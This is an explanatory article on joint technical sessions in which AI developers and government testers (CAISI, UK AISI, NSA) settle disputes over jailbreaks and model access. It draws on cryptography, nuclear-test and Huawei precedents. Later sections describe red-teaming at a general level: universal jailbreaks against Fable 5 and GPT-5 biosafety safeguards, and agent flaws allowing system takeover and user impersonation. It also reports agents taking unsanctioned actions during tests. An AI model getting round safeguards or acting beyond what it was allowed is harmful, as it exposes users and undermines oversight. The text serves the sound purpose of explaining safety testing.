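# Joint technical sessions between AI developers and government security researchers in disputes over model access

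## What a joint technical session is and what it can settle

In June 2026, senior technical staff from the American AI company Anthropic went to the US Commerce Department to discuss one reported flaw in its model Claude Fable 5. The company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the flaw, but government testers considered its changes inadequate and asked for more. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026) reported the visit. The account of the disagreement comes from a US official, who is not a neutral party, speaking to Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

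A joint technical session is a working meeting, or a longer period of testing, in which a developer's staff and government researchers examine the same model, finding or fix. The term has no legal standing. In the United States, the closest thing to a legal setting for these sessions is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models. It contains no procedure for when a company and the government disagree about what the tests found.

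Developers and government researchers work together because each side lacks something the other has. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published when the British government set up its own testing body, said that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, and that only governments could run tests that draw on very sensitive national-security knowledge. A company knows how its model and protections work, but it may know much less about what hostile hackers can already do without the model.

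### Models, safeguards and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its ability to find faults in software, for example, can help a programmer but can also help someone break into a computer system, so developers release these models with safeguards to stop them from giving dangerous help. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the June dispute, describes several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for patterns of misuse. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful.

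A classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one, and a developer can accept more errors of one kind to get fewer of the other. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests it believed to be harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. This complicates any argument about a reported flaw, because someone who gets past the classifier may have reached only the harmless requests within that margin.

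A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official learns little from the mere existence of a jailbreak. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system the British testers had tried remained open to some form of bypass. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The useful questions to argue about are how much a given jailbreak unlocks and how hard it was to find.

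Much of this knowledge comes from red-teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it fail, with its owner's permission. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, so their work is a form of safeguard evaluation, which tests how well a model's protections withstand attempts to get past them. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do without those protections. For that purpose, developers often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute.

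Confusing capability tests with safeguard evaluations leads to bad decisions in both directions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in July 2026 British testers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of cyber tests on two frontier models. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access because they wanted to measure maximum capability. An official who took that result as a description of the product on sale would overrate the danger to the public. A company that responded by pointing to its classifiers would be assuming that they work, which only a safeguard evaluation can test. Fable 5 illustrates the distinction because it shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic released only to a small number of trusted partners.

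### The government bodies

Four public bodies appear repeatedly in these disputes. They test and advise, and they mostly depend on what companies choose to show them.

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's model-testing office. It runs evaluations by agreement with developers, who take part "on a voluntary basis" according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and it cannot compel them to. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as NIST's page has it.
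- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's counterpart. It tests both capabilities and safeguards, also by voluntary agreement. Its founding paper states that it is "not a regulator", that it will not designate any system as safe and that it holds no responsibility for release decisions.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for signals intelligence and for the protection of the government's most sensitive systems. Under the June 2 order its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capability passes a set threshold. The order gives the agency no power to demand a model or to block its release.
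- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cyber policy. The U.S. Code, under the heading *National Cyber Director*, makes its head the president's principal adviser on the subject and leaves the powers of other agencies as they were. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director has no independent authority beyond hiring staff.

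The testers at CAISI could not restrict a model themselves. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had that legal power, acted on the president's direction and told Anthropic's chief executive that export controls were coming. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which put the testers close to him but did not guarantee them influence. It is also a very small office, with a budget of $10 million a year according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

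Britain has no equivalent power to make a developer submit a model for testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, regards this as a gap and in July 2026 called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for public release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system, arguing that the leading developers already provide access before release, but he has not ruled out legislation.

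### Three kinds of access dispute

An access dispute is a disagreement over who may use a model, who may test it, or on what terms a government may use it. Technical work is much more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

A dispute over who may use a model often starts from a claim about danger, which researchers can examine. In the June 2026 case, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Engineers could work on reproducing the reported jailbreak and repairing the safeguards.

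A disagreement over who may test a model is harder to settle by testing, because one party is refusing to allow the test. In September 2026 Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* gives the details. ONCD had no power to compel the companies, but a White House request can carry weight with an American company even without a statute behind it. By October Narayan had announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he attributed this to "the conversations we've had" with the US government and did not credit any technical finding.

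Policy and contracts mostly determine how a government may use a model. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration blacklisted the company, according to The American Bazaar. Tests could inform that dispute, for instance by measuring how often a model misidentifies a target. But the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a supplier may forbid these uses.

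### The four questions

When a dispute does turn on a technical finding, it helps to break it into four questions:

1. Is the finding real?
2. How much does it add to what attackers already have?
3. Does the fix work?
4. Is the remaining risk acceptable, and who decides?

Whether a finding is real is the easiest of these questions to test. Researchers repeat the reported technique and see whether they get the reported result. A session can confirm a bypass with one success, but it can't prove that a model has none, however many attempts fail. The British founding paper likewise warned that evaluations may be unable to assure that safeguards are effective.

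To find out what the flaw adds, researchers need a baseline of what an attacker could do anyway with older models or ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models already on the market could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the reported case. That is the right sort of evidence, though the company produced it in its own defence. The choice of baseline matters because a jailbreak may add nothing compared with another firm's public model but a lot compared with what an amateur could do alone. Both comparisons are valid, so people who have not agreed on one beforehand can go on disagreeing even when they have the same results.

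Experiments can also test whether the fix works, but a single block rate can mislead. If a classifier stops 99 attempts in 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that watches for misuse may shut out an account long before its hundredth try. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing how often an attacker can try, what the model produces when an attempt succeeds, and whether a slight rewording defeats the new filter. The effect on harmless requests matters too, and Anthropic acknowledged that its repaired classifier flagged more of them during routine coding work.

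Researchers can report that a technique now fails in nearly every case and that what gets through is of little use to an attacker. Those findings don't determine how much remaining risk a country should accept in exchange for a model's benefits, or which official may bind a company to that decision. Anthropic noted that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

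A threshold fixed in advance would partly turn this judgement into a measurement. The June 2 order provides for such a threshold, and once it exists the NSA can measure a model against it. Somebody still has to set the threshold and decide what happens when a model crosses it. Under the order, crossing it does not by itself bar a release.

### How a session runs

Sessions differ in length and formality, but they usually follow the same order because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

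A joint technical session begins with the people who found the flaw sharing their exact prompts, the model's version and settings, its answers, and the number of tries they needed. These people may work for neither the developer nor the government. In the June case, researchers at Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, had written the report. Secrecy can make the exchange one-sided. Under the June 2 order, the government does its cyber benchmarking in a classified process and shares assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model caused concern without seeing the test. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which eases the problem when the company's staff have clearance.

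Both sides then reproduce the finding on the same version of the model. They need to repeat it many times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They also need to record which safeguards were running, so that no one mistakes a capability result for a failure of the safeguards. Next, the researchers establish a baseline by giving the same task to weaker models, or to people with ordinary tools, and measuring how much of the reported result those models or people can match.

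If the flaw is real and worth closing, the developer builds a fix. In June, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government's researchers then retest, ideally with the original technique, variations the developer has not seen, and harmless requests that show how much the fix disrupts ordinary use. Independent testing matters because engineers tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they designed the fix. Fixing and retesting can take more than one round. According to the US official, both CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes in June.

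Finally, the researchers report to the officials who make the decision. A useful report separates the measurements from the recommendation and lists the points on which the two teams still disagree, so that officials can tell whether a dispute is about facts or judgement. In June, the heads of several agencies made the decision, approving the changes one by one before the models came back on July 1.

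## Three precedents: cryptography papers, nuclear tests and Huawei equipment

Governments brought technical experts from opposing sides together in security disputes long before those disputes involved AI models. In the late 1970s the NSA and American academics argued over cryptography papers, and the agency could not share the secret information that explained why it thought the papers were dangerous. In 1988 American and Soviet specialists measured the same two nuclear explosions. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a laboratory in England where security-cleared staff examined the equipment it sold to British phone networks.

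### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s the NSA had little reason to worry about universities, because governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Two people using an older code must first agree on a secret key. In the new scheme each person publishes one key and keeps a second one private, so strangers can write to each other securely. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's director at the time for Stanford's magazine, found that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified even though it accepted that they had used no classified material.

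In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the institute and the authors might be prosecuted under arms export laws, which treated coding devices as munitions and also covered technical data about them. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later explained that even a talk inside the United States could fall under these rules, because foreigners in the audience might carry the information abroad.

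Meyer gave only his home address in the letter, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting graduate students speak, because the university would find it harder to defend them. On October 10 Hellman presented two students' work while they stood on the stage with him. The government took no action.

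The government did impose secrecy orders on two inventions. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and no end date (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982). Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests the government withdrew both orders in 1978, and the NSA began requiring approval from a board of its most senior staff before it requested another.

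The NSA had reason to worry that a published paper might alert a foreign government to weaknesses in that government's codes, or give it a code the agency could not break. A paper might also reveal principles behind American codes, which stay in use for decades. In 1982 the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030. An internal panel told Inman he could do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate. He first sought a law, but the agency's own historians describe the bill as "dead on arrival".

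In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that using the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. It added that courts might uphold a requirement to submit papers for review if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which did not bind the NSA.

#### The study group and its proposal

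At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, paid for it. The group's nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies.

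The group met to find a rule for handling papers. It never sought security clearances, so the NSA could not show the academics a case in which open research had caused it to lose a source of intelligence. They agreed to accept the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. In a 1980 report in the U.S. Congress serial set, the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the public members had taken the threat to national security on faith. The committee also found that, as of mid-September, they had not received copies of the Justice Department's opinion. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) says that the NSA made the group aware of the opinion during its meetings, so members may have known of it before they could read it.

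The NSA wanted legislation that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic information without a licence from the agency. The group refused to endorse compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

*Communications of the ACM* printed the result as Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (July 1981). Under the proposal, the NSA would consult the technical societies and define the areas of research that concerned it. It would then invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted and explain them as far as it could.

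An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply, even after the committee's verdict.

Only Davida voted against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for government controls.

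#### How the review worked in practice

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the procedure, according to Wallerstein. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce gives a much bleaker account two years later. He calls the scheme a failure and quotes a 1982 book on the NSA, according to which researchers had almost completely ignored it.

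The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Wallerstein estimated that the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers is a substantial share. Some of them might have reached the NSA anyway, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already sent the agency all its cryptography research. Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

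Two objections in 46 papers do not show that open research carried little risk, because the scheme covered only authors who chose to take part, and a single paper could matter more than all the others. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" result might slip through, perhaps because the journal and the agency were reading it at the same time.

The agency had a poor record of spotting such results in advance. It had reviewed an NSF grant application from Ronald Rivest of MIT and raised no objection. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used public-key systems. According to the NSA's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was too general for reviewers to see the threat. In 1980 the agency did warn the NSF about new proposals by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman. The NSF funded both men, but added grant conditions that let it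 have sensitive results reviewed before publication.

The NSA had also worked much more closely with an outsider. In the mid-1970s it gave a security clearance to Walter Tuchman of IBM, who was designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, a code for government and commercial computers. The NSA's declassified history describes a joint effort to strengthen the design against every attack except brute force, or trying each possible key. At the same time, the agency pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 1/256 as many to try as with a 64-bit key.

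Academics who had not taken part suspected a hidden weakness in the standard. A Senate committee cleared the NSA in 1977, but that did little to quiet them. In 1979 Inman publicly said it was "totally false" that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it. The declassified history shows that the critics were right about the pressure to shorten the key. Engineers with security clearances had examined the design together, but outsiders could not check what they had agreed or why.

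Congress never passed the law Inman wanted. The NSA relied more on its influence over research funding and technical standards, where it did not need authors' consent. Inman had first tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, but decades later he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly researchers could make it available. He had come to worry about foreign theft from poorly protected American companies, which was close to the argument Hellman had made in 1977.

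### The Joint Verification Experiment

On July 3, 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976 both countries said they were observing the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, which the Soviet government denied. The American evidence came mostly from seismic stations thousands of kilometres from the Soviet tests.

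#### Why the rock mattered

Any explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to detect from the other side of the world, but working out its yield, the energy it released, is harder. Scientists first measure the size of the seismic waves and convert it into a magnitude. They then turn the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions whose yields they know. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give its general form:

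M = A + B log q + b

Here M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants derived from past tests, and b corrects for the geology of the test site.

The Americans had fitted their formula mainly to explosions in Nevada, where the upper mantle is unusually hot and weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less of their energy, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), a geophysicist and a defence analyst, also attribute the difference to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle.

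Someone who leaves out b will overestimate every Soviet test by the same factor, 10^(b/B). Adding seismic stations will not help, because averaging removes random errors but not an error that all the readings share. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot in Alaska. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual figure.

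Scientists can calibrate the formula for a site if they learn the true yield of one explosion there by some other means. They can then compare that yield with the magnitude and solve for b. Several such explosions give a better value, since each reading contains random error and the rock can vary within a site. To allow this, the 1974 treaty required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify. The two governments therefore argued about compliance without a calibrated formula, and their dispute helped delay the treaty that would have supplied one.

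#### How uncertainty became an accusation

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well over the 150-kiloton limit, and the Carter administration protested in private. The centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction for geology. They chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. This made lawful tests near the limit more likely to look like violations.

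Random error remained even with the right correction. The government described its seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine show how scientists could have reduced this uncertainty by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods with a factor of two give about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. They write that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected if none had broken the limit.

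Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. This was misleading about how much a government could cheat without being detected, because it could not choose which way the measurement error would fall. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and about the same chance of appearing to exceed 600.

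The Reagan administration wanted to replace remote seismology with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, gives the argument for the change, which was that remote seismic techniques were not accurate enough for effective verification.

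The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Near the treaty limit, however, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that on-site measurement would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee no technical evidence when it asked.

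#### Two explosions measured by both sides

In 1987 senior specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their plan, in which each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site and both would measure the yield. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in 1988. The first test took place in Nevada that August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments also exchanged the yields of earlier tests, twelve years after they had begun to observe the limit on test yields.

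Several dozen Soviet scientists travelled to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX. The *Washington Post* reported that the system measured the explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument Washington had dismissed as unreliable, had measured it at 140. Neither government had reason to claim a violation, and neither did, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 could mean a yield anywhere from about 125 to 212 kilotons. Yet the American accusations against the Soviet Union had also rested on readings above 150 kilotons.

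The experiment gave each side direct experience of the other's instruments and a better basis for converting magnitudes into yields. Outsiders learned less because the US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion or of five earlier Soviet tests, although Soviet officials said they had no objection. Researchers compared four yields published in a Soviet journal with signals recorded in Norway. All four agreed to within 30 per cent, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Four comparisons are limited evidence, but they were consistent with the congressional study.

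In June 1990 the two countries signed new protocols on verification. Each side could make seismic and on-site measurements of the other's tests when the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, and both had to exchange data. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and ratification followed on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), a group that supports such treaties, attributes this to the success of the experiment. The Bush administration had already softened the official accusation in February 1990, when it stopped speaking of "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit.

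van der Vink and Paine think that the measurement dispute was largely a cover. In their view the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to go on testing, and used the argument about a high threshold to delay talks on banning tests altogether. CORRTEX suited that purpose because inspectors must prepare the site in advance, which makes the method useless for catching a secret test. The two authors had a side in this. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan with Soviet scientists in 1986, and van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists.

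Their best evidence comes from a former official responsible for nuclear arms policy who opposed a test ban. Soon after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, he wrote that people in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because the longer the two sides spent on methods that could not police a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. A technically sound joint experiment can still be used to delay a decision, especially when one party chooses which method to test. The White House had earlier turned down a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there.

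### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Huawei became a major supplier to British telecoms networks after BT, the largest operator, chose it in 2005 to help rebuild its system. Officials worried that the Chinese state might use the company's equipment to spy on those networks or disable them, and that the equipment might contain ordinary faults that any hacker could exploit. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

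Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who were British nationals with high-level security clearance. They could inspect the source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built. They reported their findings to Huawei, to the network operators and to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, whose cyber experts later became the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

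Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. After a review by the prime minister's national security adviser, the government created an oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. Other members came from government departments and the phone companies. The board published an annual report and hired an outside auditor each year to check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

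These reports were reassuring for several years, but in July 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. One reason was that the centre could not reliably confirm that the source code it inspected matched the compiled software running in British networks. To check, staff needed to rebuild the software from the source and get a match. Huawei's build process was too inconsistent for them to do this reliably, so a clean inspection proved little about the equipment in use.

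The March 2019 report was harsher. The board found further serious defects in how Huawei wrote and maintained software, and no material progress on the problems from the year before. In one product the staff counted 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used security library. A manufacturer has to fix any flaw in every copy, and can easily miss some. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but the board said it had not yet seen anything to make it confident that the programme would succeed.

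The same report stated that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's critics could correctly cite years of bad engineering, and the company could reply, also correctly, that the inspectors had not alleged sabotage. The centre had initially feared deliberate back doors, but it found a great deal of carelessness, which could put a network at risk whoever was responsible.

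On January 28, 2020, with these findings already public, the British government decided to let Huawei stay. It barred the company from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. The government reasoned that operators could limit the risk from a supplier they did not fully trust by restricting where they used its equipment.

That decision lasted less than six months. In May the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made anywhere with American technology. The NCSC reviewed the effect and advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, so British experts could no longer expect to manage the risk of future equipment. On July 14 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had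 by the end of 2027.

Ministers were also under political pressure to exclude Huawei. The Trump administration had lobbied the British government for a ban, and a group of Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against the January decision. It is hard to say whether ministers would have kept Huawei without that pressure. The NCSC's argument was still technical, and it did not depend on any new discovery in Banbury.

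### The four questions in the three cases

The cryptographers could not properly test whether the danger was real or how much a paper would add to what foreign governments knew, because the evidence was secret. They agreed instead that the author would hear the NSA's advice and then decide whether to publish. This arrangement resolved the cases of two difficult papers, but it gave neither side a way to show the other that its general view of the risk was wrong.

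The nuclear dispute was much better suited to joint work. Whether a bomb exceeded 150 kilotons is a question of fact, and measuring an explosion together can remove an error that years of argument could not. But scientists could not determine how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates because they expected to notice repeated cheating and thought an occasional oversized test would gain the Soviet Union little. The Reagan administration considered the same uncertainty too large and called the treaty unverifiable.

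Staff at the Banbury centre established that the defects were real and could tell the board that Huawei had not fixed them. It was less clear how much the defects added to the risk, because Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, had no comparable centre in Britain and nobody could compare their software with Huawei's on equal terms. Ministers accepted the remaining risk in January 2020 but rejected it in July. By then, Huawei might no longer have been able to build the products the centre had spent years inspecting.

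## How developers and government testers worked together in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic gave American government testers access to their models at a time when no agency was restricting those models, whereas Huawei had opened its laboratory because British officials already distrusted its equipment. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* on August 29, 2024, that each company had signed a voluntary memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). CAISI would receive major new models before and after their public release and, in close collaboration with UK AISI, suggest safety improvements to the companies.

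### Two joint tests before release

In autumn 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and checked the results for faults in their own set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the set-up before running the full tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the length of their access only as "a limited period". The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

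CAISI tested the new model on 40 published hacking challenges. The model solved 13, and the best comparison model solved 14. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them unpublished. The new model solved 36 per cent of those at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, and the best comparison model solved 29 per cent.

Both institutes also bypassed the version of the safeguards they tested. CAISI did so in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI did so routinely with a mix of public and private ones. Anthropic still released the model. This was less of a concern, at least for hacking, because the model was little better at it, if at all, than models already on the market.

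In December the institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1, though without a safeguard test. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model solved 45 per cent of CAISI's 40 challenges when it had ten attempts at each, but averaged only 35 per cent on single attempts. The higher figure is more useful for judging danger, since a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. With 40 challenges, the standard error is about eight percentage points, almost as large as o1's ten-point lead over the best comparison model.

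The institutes' publications differ on one result. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for the public, reports that o1 solved 36 per cent of the British apprentice-level tasks and the best comparison model solved 46 per cent. The technical report gives 46 per cent for both. An official who read only the summary would have thought o1 was clearly weaker.

In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and repeated the warning for o1. They had tested a few subject areas for a short time, using methods that were still changing. They expected users with more time to find better ways of using the models and, in Claude's case, more thorough ways around its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than a human doing it by hand would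 have cost, so the models might have done better with a bigger budget.

The version of o1 they tested also differed from the one released to the public. It made errors when using software tools, which the testers tried to work around, and it lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the release. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025).

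It is unclear whether either company changed anything because of these tests. UK AISI often withheld that information and its results, citing security and intellectual property. In 2025 the testers went beyond measurement and reported specific flaws for the companies to fix. In some cases they also attacked the fixed versions.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer and on websites for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team later attacked the released version, which people were already using, and found flaws in it.

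The testers found two previously unknown flaws in the agent. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more work, they found a way past those protections and built a demonstration that succeeded about half the time.

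This is a problem for anyone who has to judge a flaw's severity soon after its discovery. The flaws had not changed between the two assessments. If officials had met a little earlier to decide how serious the flaws were, CAISI's own experts would have told them there was little to worry about.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The company does not mention a retest by CAISI, so its statement is the only evidence that the fix worked.

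### UK AISI's months with OpenAI

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted much longer. In May 2025 its staff began attacking the safeguards that were meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to do biological harm. They were looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
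- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the reasoning that its safety monitors, AI systems that check conversations, write out before they reach a verdict
- the option of having some protections switched off, so that they could test others separately

Testers with the company's internal guidance can tell whether an answer that got through was a failure or was allowed on purpose. A helpful-only model shows them what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak. The monitor's reasoning can show why it allowed one request and blocked another.

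OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for misuse so it would not keep banning the testers. The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so the testers could follow up an earlier result.

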